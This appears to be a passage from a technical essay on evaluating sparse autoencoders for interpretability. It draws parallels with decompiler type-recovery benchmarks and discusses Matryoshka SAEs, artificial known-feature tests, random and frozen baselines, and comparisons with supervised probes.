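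Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to stop specific latents from replacing general ones. It trains several dictionaries at once, each inside the next. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest used the first 2,048 latents and the largest all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all the sizes:

```
loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²
```

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. (Their design limits the number of active latents directly, so it needs no sparsity penalty.)

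Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary loses the s direction and its error goes up. Training therefore tends to keep that latent active, and a later latent only has to add t.

The Matryoshka SAE made fewer of the mistakes it was meant to prevent. With 40 active latents per token, its absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE used three. The drawbacks were modest. Explained variance fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. Absorption usually gets worse as dictionaries grow, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Matryoshka SAEs are an exception. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Gemma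 Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss.

However, the smallest dictionary is itself a narrow SAE, so it is subject to hedging. *Feature Hedging* shows that a Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging adds some of "short" to the general latent's reading direction, while absorption subtracts it. The paper therefore gives each dictionary size its own weight in the loss, so that the two errors can partly cancel. In an artificial example with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result.

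On Gemma 2 2B, the best setting gave each dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This setting beat standard and Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, but results on one related measure were better with heavier inner weights, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every feature, because features differ in how often they occur together.

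Nesting doesn't solve the other problems in this section. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the Matryoshka SAE was one of three designs that missed over 90 per cent of the features. It found a few more features of moderate frequency but lost some of the most common ones. The test had no general and specific features, so the design could not benefit from nesting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs find the same latents.

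The successful repairs in decompilers mostly use evidence already in the code, such as a write that starts a new value or a push that moves the stack pointer. The Matryoshka loss instead adds a preference for dictionaries in which general latents come first, without adding evidence about how the network uses its activations. This preference helps if the network's features are arranged that way.

Even then, the hierarchy is incomplete. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier designs of this kind, including Matryoshka SAEs, don't show which general latent a specific one belongs to. A researcher who finds both "starts with S" and "short" in the dictionary still has to work out that they are related, just as a reader of Hex-Rays' output has to work out that v8 and v9 are.

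## Tests against known answers

Researchers need many variables, and the right answer for each, to measure how common each kind of mistake is. Debug information provides both for programs, although the source types it records may not be the only ones that fit the binary. Neural networks have no equivalent, so interpretability researchers have built substitutes from artificial activations, compiled networks and labelled images.

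### Five decompilers and one answer key

Soni and colleagues compiled 170 C programs from Nixpkgs, a large public software collection, with and without optimisation. They ran five tools on the stripped binaries: Hex-Rays, Binary Ninja, Ghidra, angr and a Ghidra plugin that implements Retypd's algorithm. They counted a reported variable as real if the debug information listed one at the same offset in the same function's stack frame. The final results cover 94 unoptimised and 106 optimised binaries.

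In the unoptimised binaries, the key contained 28,564 variables. Hex-Rays reported 18,926, of which 3,978 were spurious. That leaves 14,948 real ones, and Hex-Rays gave 10,194 of those the right type. The benchmark's four measures follow from these counts:

```
coverage            = real variables found / variables in key = 14,948 / 28,564 = 52.3%
accuracy            = correctly typed / variables in key      = 10,194 / 28,564 = 35.7%
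precision           = correctly typed / variables reported    = 10,194 / 18,926 = 53.9%
false positive rate = spurious / variables reported           =  3,978 / 18,926 = 21.0%
```

A false positive rate normally divides the false positives by all actual negatives, but here it is the share of the output that matches nothing in the source. The remaining 25.1 per cent of Hex-Rays' output consists of real variables with the wrong type. Hex-Rays missed far more variables (13,616) than it mistyped (4,754).

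The next table gives all five tools' results in per cent, first without optimisation and then with it:

| Tool | Coverage | Accuracy | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 52, 88 | 36, 50 | 54, 22 | 21, 61 |
| angr | 54, 77 | 29, 29 | 36, 9 | 33, 76 |
| Binary Ninja | 31, 61 | 19, 27 | 38, 12 | 37, 73 |
| Ghidra | 31, 60 | 22, 30 | 41, 12 | 42, 76 |
| Retypd plugin | 34, 48 | 20, 17 | 20, 1 | 65, 97 |

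No single measure would be enough to judge a tool. On optimised code, the Retypd plugin found almost half of the variables, but it reported 57,944 variables when the answer key had 3,492. Soni and colleagues warn that the public plugin may not reflect the published algorithm, so this is weak evidence against Retypd itself.

### Structs, arrays and pointers

Hex-Rays' results on unoptimised code look quite different for each kind of variable:

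| Kind | In the key | Found | Correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structs | 800 | 747 | 162 (20%) |
| Arrays | 535 | 510 | 46 (9%) |
| Pointers | 12,600 | 5,462 | 2,424 (19%) |

It found 93 per cent of the structs, but a match requires only the right starting offset. In Zheng and colleagues' function, Hex-Rays printed the point p as two variables, v8 and v9. Because v8 starts where p starts, the benchmark would count p as found with the wrong type and v9 as spurious. Soni and colleagues were surprised that coverage was higher in functions with structs and arrays than in functions without them. The matching rule probably explains part of this difference.

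The benchmark counted a struct's type as correct only if the decompiler identified a named struct, such as the C library's `FILE`. Hex-Rays did this best, while angr scored 2.5 per cent and the Retypd plugin 4.5 per cent. However, angr and Retypd were the only tools that could build a new struct layout from the code, and the benchmark did not evaluate those layouts. It therefore provides little evidence about structs that a programmer invented for a single program, which are the ones analysts most need help with.

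The usual problem with arrays was length. Hex-Rays got the element type right but the length wrong for another 184 arrays, four times as many as it got fully right. Its main problem with pointers was that it missed 7,138 of them entirely, perhaps often because of simplifications like the one that removed the pointer q from Zheng and colleagues' function. Of the 5,462 it found, it recognised 3,474 as pointers and gave 2,424 the right target. With optimisation, Hex-Rays got 17 per cent of structs, 15 per cent of arrays and 41 per cent of pointers right.

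### What the benchmark leaves out

Every tool's coverage in the first table is higher with optimisation, but this doesn't show that optimisation makes variables easier to find, because the two coverage figures describe different sets of variables. The key covers only variables on the stack, and an optimising compiler keeps most variables in registers. The key therefore shrank by 88 per cent, even though there were more optimised binaries than unoptimised ones. The mix of variables on the stack also changed, with structs and arrays rising from 5 per cent of the key to 29 per cent. The benchmark also leaves out global variables.

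Precision fell for a related reason. Compilers save register contents on the stack, and debug information has no entry for these saved values, so a decompiler that prints one as a variable gets a false positive. With so few real variables left in the answer key, these false positives probably lower precision a lot.

Because Soni and colleagues kept the frame pointer in optimised code, their figures for it may also be too optimistic for ordinary software.

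Finally, they excluded files over 800 KB and any binary that one of the tools failed to finish. This keeps the comparison fair, since every tool is tested on the same programs, but the slowest tool's failures partly determined which programs were included. Large programs may well be harder, as they were for Balakrishnan's analysis, and this test doesn't measure how well a decompiler handles them.

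### Near misses and gross errors

Bosamiya and colleagues removed the problem of finding variables from their test of TRex by giving every tool the location and size of each one. They then had to decide how to score the types. The usual choice is to count exact matches and report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

Exact-match scoring treats all errors alike. Suppose a program has 100 unsigned 64-bit integers. One tool labels them all signed, and another labels them all pointers to characters. Both tools have an F1 of zero, but the first has made an error that an analyst may never notice, while the second will send the analyst looking for strings that don't exist.

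Bosamiya and colleagues therefore ask a series of questions, ordered by how much a wrong answer frustrates a reverse engineer. Did the tool give a type at all? Do the two types agree on whether this is a pointer? On how many levels of pointer? On whether it is a struct? On the basic type, ignoring sign? On the basic type including sign? If pᵢ is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, then

```
score = p₁(1 + p₂(1 + p₃(1 + …)))
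```

This adds a point for each agreement and stops at the first disagreement. For pointers, the scoring continues with the types they point to. The results for an unsigned 64-bit integer are:

| Tool's answer | Exact match | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to a character | No | 1 |
| Struct | No | 3 |
| 64-bit floating-point number | No | 4 |
| Signed 64-bit integer | No | 5 |
| Unsigned 64-bit integer | Yes | 6 |

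The researchers ordered the questions based on their own experience, and averaging assumes each step matters equally. When they tried five random orders, the ranking of the tools did not change.

They tested 108 Unix utilities and 17 programs from SPEC, a standard benchmark suite:

| Tool | F1, utilities | F1, SPEC | Mean score, utilities | Mean score, SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 0.16 | 0.21 | 3.02 | 3.32 |
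| ReSym | 0.27 | 0.23 | 2.06 | 2.48 |
| TRex | 0.35 | 0.40 | 3.75 | 3.94 |

A trivial tool that reports only sizes averages 2.58 and 2.71. ReSym beats Ghidra on F1 but does worse on the graded score, mainly because it left many variables untyped, and each of these scores zero. When Bosamiya and colleagues gave every untyped variable the trivial tool's answer, ReSym's score rose to 3.68 on the utilities and 3.99 on SPEC, slightly above TRex's 3.95 on SPEC. The choice between ReSym and TRex therefore depends partly on how much harm a missing answer does.

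The F1 figures are also questionable because of how recall seems to have been calculated. On the utilities, Ghidra had a precision of 0.09 and a recall of 0.98. Only about 9 per cent of its answers were right, so recall can't mean the share of all source types that it got right. The calculation presumably counts a variable as missed only if the tool gave it no type. If so, a tool can raise its recall by guessing.

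Compiler optimisation had little effect on TRex's scores. Its mean score on the utilities was 3.50 without optimisation and 3.29, 3.37 and 3.53 at three increasing levels, while Ghidra's fell from 2.99 to 2.24, 2.17 and 2.19. Bosamiya and colleagues suggest that TRex is stable because an optimiser has to preserve what a program does, which is what structural types describe. This is plausible, but TRex was also given the location of every variable, which optimisation makes much harder to work out.

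### Papers that counted different things

Two papers can use the same measure and still not be comparable, because most evaluations simplify types before comparing them. If the source type is an unsigned 32-bit integer, an exact-match test rejects a signed integer, a floating-point number and Ghidra's `undefined4`, which means four bytes of unknown type. Soni and colleagues ignore whether integers are signed and convert `undefined4` to an ordinary integer, so they accept the signed integer and `undefined4` but reject the floating-point number. The rule that Bosamiya and colleagues inferred from OSPREY's output accepts all three.

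Soni and colleagues state their rules, so a reader can allow for them. Bosamiya and colleagues found that earlier papers rarely mention that they simplify types, let alone how. Simplifying types can change scores a lot. When Bosamiya and colleagues required a matching C type, Ghidra's F1 on OSPREY's test programs was about a tenth of what the OSPREY paper had reported for it.

A high score on a narrow category can mislead in the same way. Retypd's 98 per cent on read-only pointers is a real result, but Soni and colleagues object that analysts rarely care whether a pointer is read-only, and they leave the distinction out of their benchmark.

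### Artificial activations with known features

The simplest way to test an SAE against known answers is to choose the features first and build activations from them. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They also gave each SAE the number of features and the average number active at once, which nobody knows for a real model. Then they compared each true feature with the most similar latent.

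In the simpler setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In the heavy-tailed setting, TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the other designs found 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000.

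Explained variance barely reflects this failure because some features occur far more often than others. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature occurrences, and the rarer half for less than 1 per cent. An SAE could therefore miss the rarer half of the dictionary and lose almost nothing in reconstruction. High explained variance does not show that the SAE has found those rare features, which may include the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

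It's less clear what TopK's success means. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the strict limit on active latents for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch instead. But on real activations, TopK did no better than the other designs in comparisons with SAEs whose weights were partly frozen at random values, and Korznikov and colleagues concluded that its advantage came from the artificial setup.

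*SynthSAEBench* makes the artificial data more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many features form trees in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent, and some are correlated. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Researchers can test SAE designs against the same known answers and still disagree about which is best if they train and score the designs differently. *SynthSAEBench* ranks the Matryoshka SAE first among five designs, which did not include plain TopK, for matching the true directions and detecting when features are present. Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka on the same benchmark and found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. They used their own training settings and averaged the similarity between each feature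 and its nearest latent, while *SynthSAEBench* pairs latents and features one to one.

Researchers can also use known features to test the measures they apply to real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's data and checked whether their scores on standard tests rose with their match to the true features. In one such test, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a deliberately biased classifier, switch off the latents linked to the bias, and measure how much of the bias disappears. With many latents switched off, SAEs that matched the true features more closely tended to score worse. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using this test and a related one, targeted probe perturbation, whose scores fell during training on a real model. No comparable check seems to exist for the older type-recovery scores, though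 Bosamiya and colleagues' shuffled questions are a step towards one.

### Networks compiled from programs

Like artificial activations, a compiled network comes with known features, but it also uses them. *Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into networks and proposes using these networks as test cases for interpretability tools. But the paper acknowledges that compiled models are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained ones, and that people will probably never compile a full language model this way.

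For activation decomposition, the absence of superposition matters most. If every variable has its own directions, a method can succeed without separating variables that share directions, which is what SAEs are meant to do.

*InterpBench* (2024) reduces the gap by training 86 small transformers, most of them to implement circuits that Tracr generated, so their weights look more natural while the circuit remains known. Training has to ensure that the network uses the intended circuit, which an earlier training method failed to do. Among the circuit-search tools compared on the benchmark, ACDC, which tries removing connections and keeps those that affect the output, did substantially better than subnetwork probing. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

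In these tests, a method must identify which attention heads and MLPs take part in a computation. The architecture already provides the boundaries of these components, so the task is closer to working out which functions in a program call each other than to dividing a stack frame into variables. Researchers could use the same networks to test SAEs if they also recorded which direction holds each program variable, but each network implements only one algorithm, so there would be few features to find.

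### Images with labelled concepts

People can also label what is in the inputs. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs of birds with labels for details such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. They trained SAEs on activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and for each label looked for latents that were active on the same images the label applied to.

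They compared two ways of matching latents to labels. The first picks the single best latent for each label. The second adds latents one at a time, choosing each to cover labelled images the earlier ones missed, and stops at three or when the match no longer improves. The label counts as detected if any chosen latent is active. Suppose 100 images show a striped wing, and one latent is active on 60 of them, another is active on the other 40, and neither is active on any other image. The best single latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, for an F1 of 0.75, while the two together have an F1 of 1.

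The second method consistently gave higher scores, which suggests that SAEs often split a labelled concept between latents. But the "any latent" rule doesn't work for every split. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly represented by one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Detecting a striped belly requires both latents to be active, because the first also responds to striped wings and the second to plain bellies.

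A latent may also match a label by coincidence, for instance because birds with a certain wing pattern tend to sit on water. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one labelled detail and keep everything else the same, then checked the edited images with a classifier and by hand. Latents for the new detail should switch on, and latents for the old one should switch off. The score is the average change in the new detail's latents minus that in the old detail's, so coincidental matches should score near zero.

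The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more latents that might match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their largest SAE had only 4,096 latents, so this advice may not apply to the far larger SAEs trained on language models.

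These labels record what people see in an image, and a vision model may not represent all of it. To get a rough upper limit on how well an SAE could match the labels, Klotz and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each label directly from the activations. Every SAE did much worse than these classifiers, so the activations contained information that the latents did not separate.

### A scorecard for decompositions

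Soni and colleagues' four measures would be useful for SAEs whenever the full list of features is known. A latent's direction would replace a variable's offset, and the inputs that activate the latent would replace the variable's type. Coverage would be the share of features with a matching latent, and accuracy would be the share whose matching latent also activates on the right inputs. The absorbed latent for words starting with S would count as found but not fully correct, because its direction is right but it doesn't activate on "short".

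Tests against known answers would gain the most from reporting the false positive rate. In Korznikov and colleagues' heavy-tailed test, three SAE designs with 3,200 latents each found at most about 290 of the 3,200 features. In each SAE, more than 2,900 latents therefore either duplicated another latent or matched no feature closely. A researcher who studied one of these SAEs without the answer key would spend most of the time on such latents, but the headline figures for recovery and explained variance don't include them.

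*SynthSAEBench* already has much of such a scorecard, with separate scores for directions, for precision and recall, and for uniqueness. Uniqueness is the number of different features that are closest to some latent, divided by the number of latents. But every latent has a closest feature, however poor the match. If 4,096 latents picked their closest features at random from 16,384, uniqueness would still be about 88 per cent. A false positive rate that counted latents below a minimum similarity to their closest feature would catch this.

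That minimum has no natural value. Two offsets are either equal or not, but a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a feature still has 36 per cent of its squared length in other directions. A graded score like TRex's would suit directions better than a single cutoff. Researchers should also break down results by how common a feature is, much as Soni and colleagues separate structs from pointers.

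Image labels can show that an SAE missed a striped wing, but a latent that matches no label may represent something real that nobody annotated. Debug information is complete for the stack variables that the benchmark covers, so Soni and colleagues can call an extra variable spurious.

### How far artificial networks resemble trained ones

Researchers who test methods on artificial data usually argue that these tests are easier than the real task, so a method that fails them is unlikely to work on a language model. *SynthSAEBench* and *InterpBench* both make this argument. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only make their test harder.

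This holds only if the artificial data are easier in every way that matters, and theirs may not be. When k other features are active at strength one, in random directions in n dimensions, the typical interference in reading a feature is about √(k/n):

```
Korznikov and colleagues:  √(20/100) ≈ 0.45
SynthSAEBench:             √(34/768) ≈ 0.21
```

In the first case, the interference is almost half as strong as the feature. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues' features are much more crowded, so some of the failures in their test could come from crowding that real SAEs don't face. The failures on SynthSAEBench are better evidence, and no design got a perfect score there either.

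*SynthSAEBench* also reproduces several patterns seen with real language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations relatively poorly but do well on tests of individual latents. This agreement makes the benchmark more credible, but its designers chose to include hierarchy and correlation partly because earlier work had linked them to known SAE failures. The benchmark can't reveal a problem caused by a property of language models that nobody has thought to include.

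Representative benchmarks are much easier to make for decompilers, because the tests can use real programs built with the same compilers that produce the binaries analysts care about. By contrast, success on an artificial network is weak evidence about a language model. TopK fell from 99.9 per cent to 43 per cent when Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often each feature appeared, and nobody knows those frequencies for a real model.

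## Tests against trivial and random baselines

A tool with no information about a program's types would still score some points, so TRex's graded score of 3.745 on the Unix utilities doesn't by itself measure how much type information TRex recovered.

### Labelling every variable "undefined"

The trivial tool in Bosamiya and colleagues' test labels each variable "undefined" at its correct size, so an eight-byte variable becomes `undefined8`. Under exact matching, the tool gets an F1 of zero because no source type has that name. On the graded scale, `undefined8` gets four of the six points for an unsigned 64-bit integer, because the label correctly implies that the variable is neither a pointer nor a struct. It gets only one point for a pointer.

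| Tool | Mean score | Gain over trivial tool | Mean score with gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tool | 2.583 | 0 | 2.583 |
| Ghidra | 3.019 | 0.436 | 3.023 |
| TRex | 3.745 | 1.162 | 3.821 |
| ReSym | 2.064 | −0.519 | 3.675 |

TRex's score is 24 per cent higher than Ghidra's, but its gain over the trivial tool is 2.7 times Ghidra's. The gain better measures what each tool adds, because any tool could get 2.583 points using only the sizes that the researchers supplied.

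ReSym scored lower than a trivial baseline, which pointed to a fault in the test. ReSym predicts types for variables in decompiled code. These variables don't always correspond to real regions of memory, and the test had failed to match many of them to the ground truth. Without the baseline, a reader might have concluded that ReSym was bad at predicting types.

The last column shows what Bosamiya and colleagues call generous scoring, which fills the gaps with the trivial tool's labels. This raises ReSym's score by 1.611 points, about 44 per cent of its new score, all from labels that ReSym didn't produce. The generous score is a fair estimate of how useful ReSym would be in a decompiler that falls back on sizes when it has no better answer, but it overstates what ReSym itself inferred.

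OSPREY's developers shared some of their tool's output, which also scored below the trivial tool. The output covered only about 32 per cent of the variables and left out every variable kept in a register, including all function inputs. Bosamiya and colleagues decided against comparing the tools on the covered variables alone, because those may not be typical.

### SAEs with random parts

The right random baseline is less obvious for an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues kept part of an SAE at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. In the frozen decoder, every latent writes a fixed random direction, and only the encoder is trained. In the softly frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the frozen encoder, each latent reads a fixed random direction, and training can change only the latent's threshold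 and what it writes.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. If the usual tests measure learned features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than the baselines.

At layer 12 of Gemma, trained SAEs beat the best baseline by little or not at all. For interpretability, the baseline scored 0.87 and the SAE 0.90. This test measures how well a language model can predict, from a short description of a latent, which texts activate it. On probing, which uses a single latent to detect a concept such as a profession, the baseline scored 0.69 and the SAE 0.72. On causal editing, which tries to change one fact about something and leave the others alone, the baseline scored 0.73 and the SAE 0.72.

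These figures use whichever baseline did best on each test. The separate results show that no single baseline kept up with the trained SAE on everything:

| SAE (BatchTopK, 160 active latents) | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

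The frozen decoder's score of 0.69 also depended partly on information about real activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions to match how those activations vary, much as Bosamiya and colleagues gave their trivial tool the size of each variable. With directions drawn uniformly at random, the decoder scored 0.67.

Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test. The trained SAE scored 0.72, a gain of 0.22 over guessing, and the frozen decoder baseline scored 0.69, a gain of 0.19. The baseline therefore achieved about 87 per cent of the trained SAE's gain, which is most of it but less than the raw scores suggest.

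The causal editing score also has a floor, at about 0.5. It averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, so there was hardly any successful editing for the baselines to match. The scores on Llama were almost as close to 0.5. Only layer 12 gives a useful comparison. There, the frozen decoder scored near the floor, and the softly frozen one did as well as the trained SAE.

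Across all settings, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Each setting had only three training runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the two are equal. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs themselves.

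### What a frozen decoder can still learn

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. The SAE's probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and its interpretability score stayed at 0.790. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so it can do well on both tests by learning when its latents should activate.

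The frozen encoder is therefore the better baseline for these two tests. It did worse, with a probing score of 0.64 and only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

The softly frozen decoder can learn even more, because its directions can move. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point straight at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent doesn't have to point straight at a feature to be useful. If r is its random starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to r, the latent can move to

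```
d = 0.8r + 0.6f
```

This vector still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Several latents can also share a feature. If four are equally active, their feature parts add up to a length of 2.4, while their random parts partly cancel and reach only about 1.6.

When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. They take this as further evidence that the tests don't need learned directions. However, the stricter rule still allows a latent to have a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, and it puts no additional constraint on the latent's encoder.

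Their better argument comes from ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, one SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, yet most of its directions had hardly moved. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations accurately before it has learned many new directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to choose among random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

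### Tests that a random SAE fails

Chanin also randomised a whole SAE. He started from a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, replaced all its weights with random ones, and set the threshold so that about as many latents were active as before:

| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
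| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE did worse on all six tests, so the scores reflect something that training adds. But its probing scores were high enough that a reader who saw only those might mistake it for a weak but working SAE.

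A test that gives a random SAE a low score can still be unreliable for ranking trained SAEs. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both scored the random SAE near zero, but they are the two tests Chanin advises against using. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Noise also makes small differences hard to interpret. Chanin estimates that on the standard single-latent probing test, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and frozen decoder differed by only 0.029. A newer version of the test uses 113 tasks instead of five and can reliably detect a difference of 0.004. Repeating the comparison on it would show more clearly how much it helps to train the decoder.

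Another test does distinguish a frozen decoder from a trained one. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers understand the circuit for this task well, so they can check whether changing a few latents changes the name as intended. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a frozen decoder does markedly worse than trained dictionaries here. A likely reason is that an edit to only a few latents depends heavily on each one's decoder direction. In the causal editing test, by contrast, researchers train a mask to select which latents to change, and it may be able to combine many random directions into a useful edit.

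Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines alongside any new SAE design and comparing the results on each test. Doing so takes more work than labelling every variable "undefined", but it would show which of the design's scores depend on learned directions.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Comparison with a random SAE tests whether the dictionary has to learn anything. Researchers can also randomise the network and train an ordinary SAE on its activations, which tests whether the latents reflect anything the network learned. Abualazm and colleagues ran a similar check by giving their decompiling model the wrong binary.

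Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they used each model's weights from before training. In two others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, but only one of the two kept the original token embeddings. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

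In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart in smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

The control suggests where the interpretable latents come from. A random network still gives the same token the same embedding each time, so its activations contain information about which token it read. Random layers don't necessarily destroy this information. If an activation is x = Dz, with a sparse list of strengths z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

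```
Wx = (WD)z
```

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same, so they are just as sparse. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "dog" in a network that has learned nothing about dogs. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers may even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes to the results on transformers.

If this explanation is right, latents from a random network should mostly respond to individual tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

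```
H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)
```

where p(v) is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token v. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised networks it stayed low. Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, though, because the control also had high entropy. Its latents responded to many tokens with no pattern at all.

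Agreement between training runs also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on a random one. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run on the trained network, but very few did on the random network, even though its SAEs could still get high interpretability scores.

The gap between trained and random networks is also large for chess, where researchers can check latents against the exact board position. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many concepts already appear as rare words in the input. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces, may not appear so directly in the input.

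A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that several SAE researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, considered the result valid but thought that the method for describing latents partly explained it. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that SAEs learn more from trained networks than from random ones.

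### SAEs against simple probes

An SAE that beats every random baseline may still be less useful than a simpler method. For detecting a known concept, the obvious alternative is a supervised probe, which learns one direction in the raw activations from labelled examples.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the probe to win when labels are plentiful. A ReLU latent has strength z = ReLU(w·x + b), so for any cutoff t of zero or more,

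```
z > t   exactly when   w·x > t − b
```

A single latent with a cutoff is a linear probe whose direction comes from a fixed list. A supervised probe can use any direction, including those on the list. The SAE is most likely to beat a supervised probe when labels are scarce or unreliable, because choosing from a short list of sensible directions could then prevent fitting to noise.

The evidence so far doesn't support this hope. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression when data was scarce, when labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind also reported in 2025 that SAEs did poorly on a safety-related probing task, and said they were giving SAE research lower priority.

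Steering, which means changing activations to push a model's output in a chosen direction, is more disputed. The AxBench study found that SAEs did worse than prompting the model or adding to its activations the average difference between activations with and without the concept. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a later paper that argues, in reply to AxBench, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

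Chanin responded in 2026 that the field needs both better SAEs and better tests, and that the testing problem is solvable. Even with perfect tests, SAEs would face strong competition on known concepts. Their main advantage is that they need no labels, so they might find something nobody thought to look for.

Supervised probes can't do that, but other low-compute methods might. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary of 16,000 concepts directly from the network's output vectors, without any text or further training. The best single concept reached a probing accuracy of 0.837, against 0.891 for the best single latent in a trained SAE of about the same size. With 50 of each, the two methods were level. The dictionary takes almost no compute to build, but it does rely on what the network learned in training, since that training produced the output vectors.

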